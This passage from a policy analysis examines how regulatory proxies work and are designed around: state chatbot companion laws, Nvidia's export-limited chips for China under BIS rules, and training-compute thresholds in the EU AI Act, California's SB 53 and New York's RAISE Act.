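Plaintiffs can also sue without relying on the companion definitions. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 under their consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT hurt children and deceived adults. These laws apply to deceptive conduct by any business, which is the approach Casey and Lemley favor. Nine of the twelve states' companion laws take effect only in 2027. California's lets injured people sue for at least $1,000 per violation, so a private plaintiff may be the first to ask a court what "social needs" means.

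### What companies changed

Several companies have changed their products for minors:

- Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would ban users under 18.
- OpenAI announced in September 2025, after Raine's parents sued, that parents could link their accounts to a teenager's, turn off memory and get an alert if the system detected acute distress.
- Meta added parental controls and daily time limits to its chatbots.

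The committee's staff attributed these changes to lawsuits and growing concern, but that doesn't establish each company's motive. Character.AI's ban came about two weeks after California enacted its first companion law, and after several lawsuits and much bad publicity. Any of these could have been decisive. The ban can't have been a response to Adam's Law, which legislators proposed the next year. But it will help Character.AI under that law, because Eichen and Leong explain that an operator that identifies and excludes minors escapes most of the new duties.

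None of these changes takes a product out of the companion category, since the adult version can do everything it did before, so they aren't strategic redesigns like Pennsylvania's skill machines. With adults, OpenAI has moved closer to the category. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT could "act like a friend", which would make it harder to argue under New York's 2025 law that the company never designed it to simulate a relationship.

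### Should actual use decide?

The argument for judging a chatbot by its actual use is that the harm comes from the user's relationship with it, whatever the provider calls the product. A test based on design or marketing lets a company profit from lonely users while telling regulators that it sells a research tool.

Providers reply that they can't control what people say to a chatbot. A Pennsylvania trial court ignored how customers play skill machines for the same reason, which helped the machines' owners. Ignoring actual use hurts chatbot companies, however, because almost any modern assistant can act as a friend. TechNet warned that rules written for companions would also apply to a productivity assistant that a 17-year-old uses for schoolwork.

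A chatbot provider also has far more control than a bar owner. It can read or scan conversations on its own servers. OpenAI has estimated from its data that roughly 560,000 weekly users may show signs of psychosis or mania. A provider can also train the model to answer differently when a user calls it her only friend.

But a test of actual use needs a record of use, and none exists before release, when Adam's Law requires a risk assessment. Gathering one means monitoring private conversations. Someone also has to decide how much companion use should bring a product under the law. Suppose 1 percent of an assistant's 200 million users treat it as a friend, and so do all one million users of a character app. A test based on a product's main use would exempt the assistant, even though it has twice as many companion users as the app. A test based on the number of companion users would cover nearly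 every popular assistant.

Capability is easier to check in advance, but it is a harsh basis for a ban. In 2025 California's legislature passed a bill to keep minors away from any companion chatbot foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying it might amount to a total ban for minors. His concern was reasonable, because a determined user can get harmful output from most language models. Connecticut has since passed a law with a similar test.

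New York's 2026 law largely avoids the question of what a chatbot is for by covering almost all chatbots and restricting particular outputs "at any point" in a conversation. The difficulty then lies in defining those outputs. Gluck told ABC News that several of the categories of output are broad or undefined, which leaves unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends".

For example, the law bans flattery, but a chatbot that tells a 15-year-old her essay has a strong opening may be flattering her or giving accurate feedback. Another provision stops the chatbot from using health information or personal matters she mentioned in an earlier session. This makes it harder for a companion to exploit her confidences, but it also means that a homework assistant she told about her dyslexia on Monday can't adjust its explanations on Tuesday unless she mentions it again.

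## AI chips made to fit under export limits

US export controls on AI chips rely on numbers that anyone can look up on a product sheet, whereas courts have yet to decide what "social needs" means in California's chatbot law. The numbers leave courts little to interpret, but manufacturers can work out exactly how much to change a chip to fit under the limits.

Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's advanced AI chips, has repeatedly made chips for China that fall just under US export limits. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which sets the limits, says it wants to keep China from using advanced chips to design weapons, speed up military decisions and expand surveillance.

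### The 2022 rule

Under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), exporters needed a license to send a chip to China if it met two conditions:

1. It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more.
2. Its processing speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, came to 4,800 or more.

Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers a chip works with. A chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second scores 4,800, as does one that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second. BIS said it would presume against granting most licenses.

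Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992 and exchanged data at exactly 600 GB/s, so the rule covered it. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing speed but exchanged data at only 400 GB/s. Nvidia said the chip met the government's "clear test" and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit, which mattered because the rule also covered chips "programmable to have" the higher speed. Nvidia did the same with its next chip, the H100, cutting the exchange speed from 900 to 400 GB/s to make the H800.

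A chip could escape the rule by failing either condition, and Nvidia chose the one that hurt its customers less. Similarly, a chatbot can escape Oregon's companion law by dropping one of three behaviors.

BIS limited the exchange speed because developers split a large model across many chips during training, and the chips must constantly send each other intermediate results. If each training step takes 50 milliseconds of computing, after which each chip exchanges 3 GB of data, the exchange takes 5 milliseconds at 600 GB/s and 7.5 at 400 GB/s. The whole step then takes 57.5 milliseconds instead of 55, or about 5 percent longer. Programmers can remove even that delay by having the chips exchange data while they compute.

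### The 2023 rule

In October 2023 BIS dropped the condition on exchange speed. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) uses two other measures. The first is total processing performance (TPP), a more precise version of the old score:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length).

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. It counts as two operations, hence the factor of 2. The second measure is performance density:

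performance density = TPP / (chip area in square millimeters).

BIS added density to stop buyers from combining many small chips. The H100 has a TPP of 15,832 and an area of 814 square millimeters, so its density is about 19.4. If a manufacturer divided it into seven small chips, each would have a TPP of about 2,260, well under a limit of 2,400, and together they would do the work of an H100. But each would also have only a seventh of the area, so its density would still be about 19.4.

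The rule sorts data center chips into three classes:

| Class | Chips covered | Exports to China |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest | TPP of 4,800 or more; or TPP of 1,600 or more with density of 5.92 or more | License required, with a presumption of denial |
| Middle | TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with density from 1.6 up to 5.92; or TPP of 1,600 or more with density from 3.2 up to 5.92 | Notify BIS, which has 25 days to object |
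| Uncovered | Everything else | No license or notice under this rule |

The A800 and H800 fell into the strictest class. Nvidia responded with three new data center chips for the Chinese market, each just under a different limit. The H20 had a TPP of 2,368, just below 2,400. The L20 had a TPP of 1,912, so its density had to be below 3.2, and it was 3.14. The L2 had a density of about 5.2, so its TPP had to be below 1,600, and it was 1,544. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) lists these three as the best chips Nvidia could still export.

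The middle class of chips resembles the graduated duties that Fox and Goldin recommend in tax law, because notifying BIS is less of a burden than applying for a license. Nvidia's new chips fell below the lowest threshold, so they did not require even a notice. Nvidia had good reason to avoid one, since it meant a 25-day wait and a possible refusal.

BIS also exempted chips with a TPP below 4,800 if their makers neither design nor market them for data centers. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, had a TPP of about 5,285. The company soon sold a slower version in China, the RTX 4090D, with a TPP of about 4,707. Like the EU's intended purpose test, the exemption relies partly on how a seller presents its product, but some buyers use gaming cards for AI. According to *Whack-a-Chip* (2024), Nvidia limits a feature that lets chips communicate directly to its data center products,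 but the startup Tiny Corp. released software in 2024 that let RTX 4090s exchange data directly.

### What Nvidia cut from the H20

The H20 performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which is 148 trillion multiply-accumulate operations. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 148 × 8 = 2,368, and its density is 2,368 / 814 ≈ 2.9, under 3.2. The density is low because the H20 is as large as an H100 but with much of its processing capacity disabled.

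Nvidia's specifications show what each redesign changed:

| Chip | TPP | Density | Data exchange with other chips | Memory speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 GB/s | 2,000 GB/s |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 GB/s | 2,000 GB/s |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 GB/s | 3,350 GB/s |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 GB/s | 3,350 GB/s |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 GB/s | 4,000 GB/s |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 GB/s | 4,800 GB/s |

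The H20 has 85 percent less processing power than the H100, which makes it a poor chip for training, but its memory is faster. Because BIS had dropped its limit on how fast chips exchange data, Nvidia could also restore that speed to the full 900 GB/s.

Fast memory is valuable for running a trained model. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored in 8 bits each, takes up 70 GB. The chip has to read all 70 GB from memory to produce each token (a word or part of a word). The H20 can do this about 57 times a second and the H100 about 48 times, so a single user gets answers faster from the H20.

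The H100 can serve more users at once, though. Each time a chip reads the parameters, it can produce one token for each of many users, up to the limit of its processing power. If each token takes two operations per parameter, or 140 billion operations, the H20 can produce at most about 2,100 tokens a second and the H100 about 14,100. The H20 could therefore serve about 37 users at full speed, and the H100 nearly 300. Real systems have other limits, but the example shows why the H20 was useful for running models despite its low TPP.

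### What Chinese developers trained

The clearest evidence on the 2022 rule comes from a technical report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek published on its V3 model in December 2024. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s for 57 days, or about 2.8 million chip-hours. Assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the company put the cost at $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments. In DeepSeek's tests, V3 performed about as well as the leading American models of the time.

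The slower exchange speed handicapped DeepSeek, but good engineers could solve the problem. DeepSeek's engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication, and wrote low-level code so that the chips could exchange data while computing. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, also used H800s. It ran the reinforcement learning stage of its M1 model, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers, on 512 of them in three weeks.

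These results support the argument in *Whack-a-Chip* that BIS set the limit on exchange speed without properly considering which models people could train on chips below it. Export controls may still have had an effect, since DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

Later Chinese models are weaker evidence of what the permitted chips can do, because developers may have used banned ones too. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the US has not allowed into China. It doesn't describe the signs. An export lawyer interviewed for the article thought the training may have taken place in data centers outside China.

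Buyers can also make up for less powerful chips by using more of them. Matching the peak processing power of DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s would take about 13,700 H20s. A cluster that size would be expensive and hard to run, but a large company could build one. A million H20s would have the processing power of roughly 150,000 H100s, and limits on individual chips do not prevent a country from buying a million.

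### Compliance or avoidance

The case for Nvidia is that the rule encouraged what it did. BIS published numerical limits instead of using a general standard so that companies would know in advance what they could sell. It reconsidered those limits in 2023 and again left some chips uncovered. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, told Reuters that December that Nvidia "can, will and should sell AI chips to China", because most would have commercial uses. If BIS wanted to deny China fast training chips but allow slower ones, then the rule worked, since the H20 had 85 percent less processing power.

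The case against Nvidia rests on the rule's purpose. BIS said in 2023 that it had learned of other chips with "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the ones it had restricted, and that the density limit was meant to prevent "technical workarounds". Shortly before the Reuters interview, Raimondo had warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a cut line in a way that enabled AI, she would "control it the very next day."

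The A800 and H800 were clearly strategic redesigns. They did much the same job as the chips they replaced, and the regulator came close to saying so. The H20 is a boundary case because it was a close substitute for an H100 when running models but much worse for training. By contrast, most customers could play Pennsylvania's skill machines exactly like slot machines.

It is unclear whether BIS also meant to restrict running models. Its 2023 rule lists China's "development and deployment" of AI models as a concern, and deployment means running them. But the same document says BIS revised the limits to make sure they covered chips for AI training. TPP is a reasonable proxy for a chip's usefulness in training but a worse one for running models, because it ignores memory. The proxy was therefore narrower than BIS's stated purpose, and Nvidia designed a chip that stayed under the TPP limit but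 was useful for running models.

The gap mattered more as developers released models that reason at length before answering, which takes more computing per use. BIS added controls on high-speed memory components in late 2024, but Nvidia could still export the H20 with that memory already attached.

### A letter in place of a rule

The government closed the gap in April 2025, sixteen months after Raimondo's warning and under a new president. It began requiring Nvidia to get a license to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory speed, exchange speed or a combination of the two. Officials cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

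This requirement was harder to design around, because it covered the features that made the H20 attractive. But the government imposed it by notifying Nvidia, without first publishing a new threshold. Nvidia had already made or ordered large numbers of H20s for China, and it took a $4.5 billion charge. The 2023 rule had made Nvidia certain that it could legally ship a chip under the rule's limits, and the government removed that certainty for the H20, which met every published limit.

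The U.S. government reversed the policy within months. In July 2025 Nvidia said the government had assured it that licenses would be granted, and in August the company agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. The license requirement stayed in place, so H20 sales now depended on whether officials chose to approve them. Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip.

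### The H200

President Trump went further in December 2025 and said he would allow sales of the H200, which has almost seven times the H20's processing power. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 GB/s.

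BIS based these numbers on existing chips. Besides the H200, the rule names AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory speed of 6,000 GB/s. In 2023, by contrast, Nvidia had designed chips to stay within limits BIS had already set. The new rule also counts memory speed, which BIS had left out of the 2023 measures.

BIS attached conditions that make redesign less useful:

- The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule.
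- The exporter must explain any changes to the chip's specifications since launch.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from each shipment.
- The total processing performance sent to China can't exceed half of what US customers have received of the same product.

Under the last condition, if US customers have received a million H200s, China can receive 500,000. A chip made only for China, as the H20 was, would have a limit of zero. A chipmaker can't meet this condition by disabling part of a chip, as it could with a TPP threshold, because the limit depends on US demand for the product.

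The new policy applies only to exports from the United States. Since the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the H200, Nvidia had to import the chips first, and the government charged a 25 percent tariff on them. BIS can still refuse an application that meets every condition. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people with knowledge of the matter.

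In practice, Chinese policy limited sales more than American policy did. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported in July that more Chinese buyers had US licenses but deliveries were negligible. Beijing started to approve some imports in August, but buyers still had to keep most of their licensed chips, understood to be up to 100,000 per company, outside mainland China (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

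By November, several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, and about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of the licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. In mid-November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them but did not explain why.

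### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese developer can use chips without importing them by renting them in a data center in Malaysia and sending its programs and data over the internet. In its 2023 rule, BIS described Chinese companies doing this and asked for comments on how to respond.

BIS acted three years later, with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS (2026) said the rule would keep companies from using remote computing to get around the limits on shipping chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a license if they know a covered chip will go to a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The limit also applies if somebody changes how a data center uses chips it already has. Separately, BIS now requires licenses for shipments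 to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

The new limit applies to the chips' combined performance, so reducing the performance of each chip no longer helps a customer that needs the same total. A data center can provide Chinese companies with up to 757 H200s, since 757 × 15,832 TPP is just under the limit of 12 million. DeepSeek's cluster for V3 was well over the limit, at 32 million TPP. But with 757 H800s working equally efficiently, DeepSeek could have done the same training in about five months instead of two. MiniMax's 512 chips would have fit under the limit.

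Operators can now try to stay under the limits by redesigning data centers instead of chips. The rule counts "linked data centers" together, meaning those whose network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider whether their sites might count as linked, and whether to separate the computing they provide to Chinese customers from their other computing.

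Splitting chips across data centers is hard for training, because chips working on one model have to exchange data constantly, but much easier for running a finished model. An operator could put a copy of the model in each of ten data centers, with 757 H200s in each, where it could answer its own users without contacting the other copies. The ten sites would be a boundary case if the operator also sent users to the least busy site, because that balances the workload across sites but the chips at different sites never work together.

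## AI models defined by training compute

Several laws classify AI models by training compute, the amount of computation used to train them. A laboratory can check an AI chip's speed by testing a sample, but it can't determine a model's training compute by examining the finished model. Regulators therefore depend on developers' own estimates and on rules about what the estimates must include.

### What each threshold triggers

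Two compute thresholds apply under the EU's AI Act, and developers can contest both. The lower one helps identify general-purpose AI models. The Act's phrase "a wide range of distinct tasks" isn't measurable, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rough criterion: the model used more than 10^23 FLOP in training and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech meets the criterion, but the Commission says it isn't general-purpose because it performs only one task.

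According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the Commission first proposed a threshold of 10^22 FLOP. It raised the threshold after deciding that the smallest models in its sample were academic projects, unlike the commercial models it wanted to cover. The criterion is still rough. In the final sample of eight, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters falls below the threshold, at 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, while one with 600 million parameters exceeds it, at 1.3 × 10^23, because its developer trained it on eleven times as much text.

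The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP matches the most advanced models and so poses "systemic risk". The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross this threshold, which can be before training starts. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the provider's other duties, including testing the model, reducing its risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting it from theft. A provider can argue that its model is less capable than the presumption implies, but its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. It has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros,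 whichever is higher.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP of training compute. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn explain in *Beyond FLOPs* that every developer of a model above this threshold has safety and transparency duties. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a company-wide safety framework and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments.

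The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it, covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a compute cost above $100 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with legislators. The amendments brought the act close to California's law and replaced the cost test with the same $500 million revenue test. The law takes effect in January 2027.

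| Law | Line | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | 10^23 FLOP, as a rough criterion | Documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data |
| EU, systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP, as a presumption | Notification, testing, risk reduction and incident reports |
| California | 10^26 FLOP | Transparency duties |
| California, large developers | 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue | A published safety framework as well |
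| New York, as amended | 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue | Safety and incident reporting from 2027 |

The 10^26 threshold comes from a 2023 executive order by President Biden, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025. The order set a second threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The drafters thought the higher threshold would miss small models of this kind that might help someone design a pathogen.

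### Estimating the total

The usual estimate for a language model is

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*,

where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens of training text. For each token, every parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition as the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many operations, so the total is six.

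The Commission gives this formula for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many newer models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only some of their parameters, so *P* should be the number of active parameters. A model with 200 billion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens uses

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

This is above the EU's threshold and well below California's. The developer could get below the EU's threshold by cutting the active parameters to 110 billion, which gives 9.9 × 10^24 operations, regardless of how many parameters the model has in total.

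DeepSeek's V3 shows how much the number of active parameters matters. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold, though V3 rivaled the leading American models. If all its parameters had been active, the formula would have given 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

Developers can also estimate training compute from their hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, the chips' peak speed and the average share of that speed they achieved. The Commission assumes a share of 50 percent in its examples. Applying that share to V3's 2.8 million chip-hours gives about 5 × 10^24 operations, 50 percent more than the first method gives. DeepSeek's chips evidently ran at closer to a third of peak speed. Unlike the developer, an outsider has to guess this share.

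The Commission accepts any method that the provider believes is accurate to within 30 percent. A provider could therefore report 9.5 × 10^24 in good faith for a model that really used 1.2 × 10^25, and this honest error would put the model on the wrong side of a sharp line. Such estimates also can't reliably separate the two companies in the opening example, at 9.9 × 10^24 and 1.01 × 10^25.

### What counts as training

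A bigger source of disagreement is which computation to include. The Commission's general rule is to count all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities, with exceptions.

| Compute spent on | Counts toward the EU's 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Writing private synthetic data, including what the developer discards | Yes |
| Writing synthetic data that is publicly available | No |
| Fine-tuning and other updates to the parameters | Yes |
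| Training a separate model that scores answers | No |
| Training a larger model that the new one learns from | No |
| Training models whose weights the developer merges | Yes |
| Experiments that only taught the developer something | No |

Synthetic data is text generated by a model for use in training. Suppose a model with 200 billion active parameters generates 5 trillion tokens and the developer keeps the best tenth. Generation takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Training a model of the same size on the half trillion tokens kept takes another 6 × 10^23 FLOP. The Commission counts both figures, because the developer had to generate all the text to select the best tenth. It excludes the compute used to generate publicly available synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell that data from other public text. Read literally, this exclusion lets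 a developer subtract 2 × 10^24 FLOP from its total by publishing the dataset, although its competitors could then use it too.

Reinforcement learning comes after the main training run and can continue after release. Suppose a developer finishes the main run of a 200-billion-parameter model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and the model then generates a trillion tokens of practice answers and trains on all of them. At eight operations per parameter per token, that adds 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP and brings the total to 1.06 × 10^25. The model has then crossed the 10^25 threshold, perhaps months after the developer concluded that it wouldn't. For this reason, the Commission expects providers to keep monitoring their totals. California's statute also counts reinforcement learning and later fine-tuning.

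Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. Suppose the 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP model above generates 2 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens used to train a student model with 50 billion active parameters. Training the student takes 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP and generating the teacher's tokens takes 8 × 10^23, so the student counts as 5.3 × 10^24. If the teacher's training counted too, the total would be 2.3 × 10^25.

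The exclusion is clearest for a company that distills somebody else's model. When a provider distills its own, the Commission's guidelines exclude the teacher's training compute, but they also treat later development by the same provider as part of the original model's life. It isn't clear whether a smaller student with its own parameters is later development or a new model. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, covered models distilled from a covered model. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn note that California's law does not address such models.

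Developers can merge two models by averaging their parameters, which takes almost no computation, but the Commission adds together the compute used to train both. If each model was trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, the merged model counts as having used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

Under a separate rule, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes a provider itself only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original took 5 × 10^25 FLOP, a company could use 1.6 × 10^25 to modify it and stay under a third, while a company that used 1.1 × 10^25 to train a new model would exceed the threshold for new models. The first company used more compute and probably has the more capable model. The one-third figure is only indicative, though, and the underlying question is whether the modification significantly changes the model's capabilities or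 risk.

When the modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. A developer that keeps its training compute secret can therefore make the rule stricter for customers who modify its model.

None of these laws counts the computation used to answer users. A developer can improve a model's performance on hard problems by having it reason longer before it answers, without any more training.

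*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four techniques that can preserve or improve a model's capabilities while reducing its training compute: fine-tuning, reusing existing models, expanding a small model into a larger one, and spending more compute when the model is in use. It recommends changing the rules to close these gaps. The European Commission's guidelines, published later that year, close some of them by requiring providers to count their own fine-tuning and the compute behind any existing parameters they build on. The total still excludes compute used to train teacher models and compute spent in use.

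### Claude models under California's line

AI models can fall below a compute threshold without their developers exploiting a loophole, because training methods keep improving. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that outside estimates of its training compute had usually been too high, and that better algorithms had contributed more than compute to recent gains.

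Those models are therefore not frontier models under California's law. The law's company-wide duties still apply to Anthropic if any of its models exceeds the threshold, and some may. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, notes that "most" still allows the company's largest models to exceed 10^26. According to the same post, Anthropic clarified that its figures include reinforcement learning, so omitting it doesn't explain the low totals.

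IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026, in Chinese) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone could miss capable models and had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation. Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53. Since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25 for large developers, although it expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

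Nvidia cut its chips' performance specifically to fit under a limit. Anthropic, by contrast, is asking for a lower limit on training compute, and there is no sign that it kept its training runs small to avoid the law. Its models seem to have fallen below the current limit because the company found ways to train them with less compute. A proxy can therefore fail even when nobody is trying to get around it.

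### What 10^25 buys a year later

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast training is becoming more efficient. They needed a way to compare models that had taken different tests, so they combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their formula for the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100 percent. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. With every model on one scale, researchers can ask how much less compute it takes each year to reach the same capability. The answer was about six times less.

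| Time since lawmakers chose the threshold | Compute needed to match the original 10^25 FLOP model | What 10^25 FLOP would have cost originally |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| One year | 1.7 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^25 |
| Two years | 2.8 × 10^23 | 3.6 × 10^26 |

After two years, a developer could match the original model with less than 3 percent of the compute. A model trained at the EU's compute threshold would then be as capable as one that had originally needed more than three times California's threshold.

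Progress may not always be this fast. In an early attempt to measure it, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that the compute needed to classify images with a fixed accuracy fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, or by a factor of about 1.7 a year. At that rate, a threshold would take more than four years to become ten times too high, compared with about 15 months at a sixfold annual rate.

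The sixfold figure has weaknesses. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't fully describe what a model can do, and any such estimate depends on knowing how much compute each model used, which most leading developers keep secret. But even at a rate of threefold a year, a threshold would be nine times too high after two years, about the time a legislature may need to pass a law and bring it into force.

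### How many models are covered

The research group Epoch AI's public list of models that it estimated used at least 10^25 FLOP in training had 33 entries when updates stopped in mid-2025. It also included 22 models that the group thought were below that threshold but couldn't rule out. Epoch AI put only two models above 10^26, xAI's Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, and called its figure for Claude Opus 4 speculative. At about the same time, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted at least 324 models likely to be over 10^23.

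These counts are now old. In May 2025 the group forecast about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 (plausible range 10 to 80) and more than 200 by 2030. Kaplan's disclosure suggests that Anthropic, at least, has been adding to that count more slowly than outsiders assumed. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens more models would probably cross the EU's threshold within months.

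The estimates may have been too high because of how outsiders make them. When a developer publishes no details, Epoch AI infers a language model's compute from its benchmark scores. In tests on models with known compute, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. They also tend to overstate the compute of a company that trains more efficiently than its peers, because the method takes good scores as a sign of high compute. Inflection, a startup, reported that its Inflection-2.5 model had used 40 percent of GPT-4's compute, which Epoch AI calculated as 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI still listed Inflection-2.5 at 10^25 FLOP, because it outperformed an earlier Inflection model that had used that much.

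Errors of this size also hide avoidance. If several developers had trimmed their runs to 9 × 10^24 to stay out of the EU's higher class, outside estimates would typically range from about 4 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25, so they would not show the cluster that should form just below a sharp threshold.

### Raising or lowering the line

The Commission can change the EU's threshold without new legislation, and governments have pressed it to do so. In *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported revising it. In February 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities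 for the year. By April, the Commission had not committed to an update.

France and Germany want to raise the EU's compute threshold, while Anthropic wants to lower California's. Either change can be justified, depending on the threshold's purpose. The AI Act targets models that match "the most advanced" ones, which the Commission has said is not a fixed level of capability. As developers use more compute for training, more ordinary models exceed 10^25 FLOP, so a threshold meant to cover only the most advanced models has to rise. A threshold meant to address a particular danger, such as help with making a biological weapon, has to fall as models need less training compute to gain that capability.

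California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to assess by January 1, 2027, whether the definition of a frontier model still fits the technology.

### Is compute a good first filter?

Compute thresholds have practical advantages over the purpose tests used for hiring software and chatbots. A developer has to reserve chips long before a large training run, so it can estimate whether the model will exceed the threshold before spending the money. The calculation takes one line. The European Commission also values having a single number that reflects both a model's size and the amount of data used to train it, because it then doesn't need to set a separate limit for each.

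Misreporting a model's training compute is harder than writing "not for hiring" in a product's terms of service. A training run of 10^25 FLOP leaves records of chip purchases or cloud bills and months of logs, and the European Commission can demand information from providers. Outsiders without those records can do little better than Epoch AI's estimates.

Defenders of a compute threshold can treat it as a first filter that selects models for examination, so they don't have to show that compute measures danger. Under the EU's rules, the developer of a harmless model above the threshold must submit a notification and do some testing, but can contest the classification. This approach works only if the filter catches nearly all of the dangerous models. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP fails at much of its purpose if models at the frontier of capability fall below it.

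Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn accept the need for a bright line but think compute is the wrong one, because data quality, training methods and a model's design also affect what it can do. One of their examples is Griffin, a Google DeepMind model that performed similarly to standard models after training on less than a sixth as many tokens. They also warn that thresholds may push developers toward designs that use less compute for reasons unrelated to safety. That push is probably weak, because compute is one of developers' largest costs and they already have a strong reason to save it.

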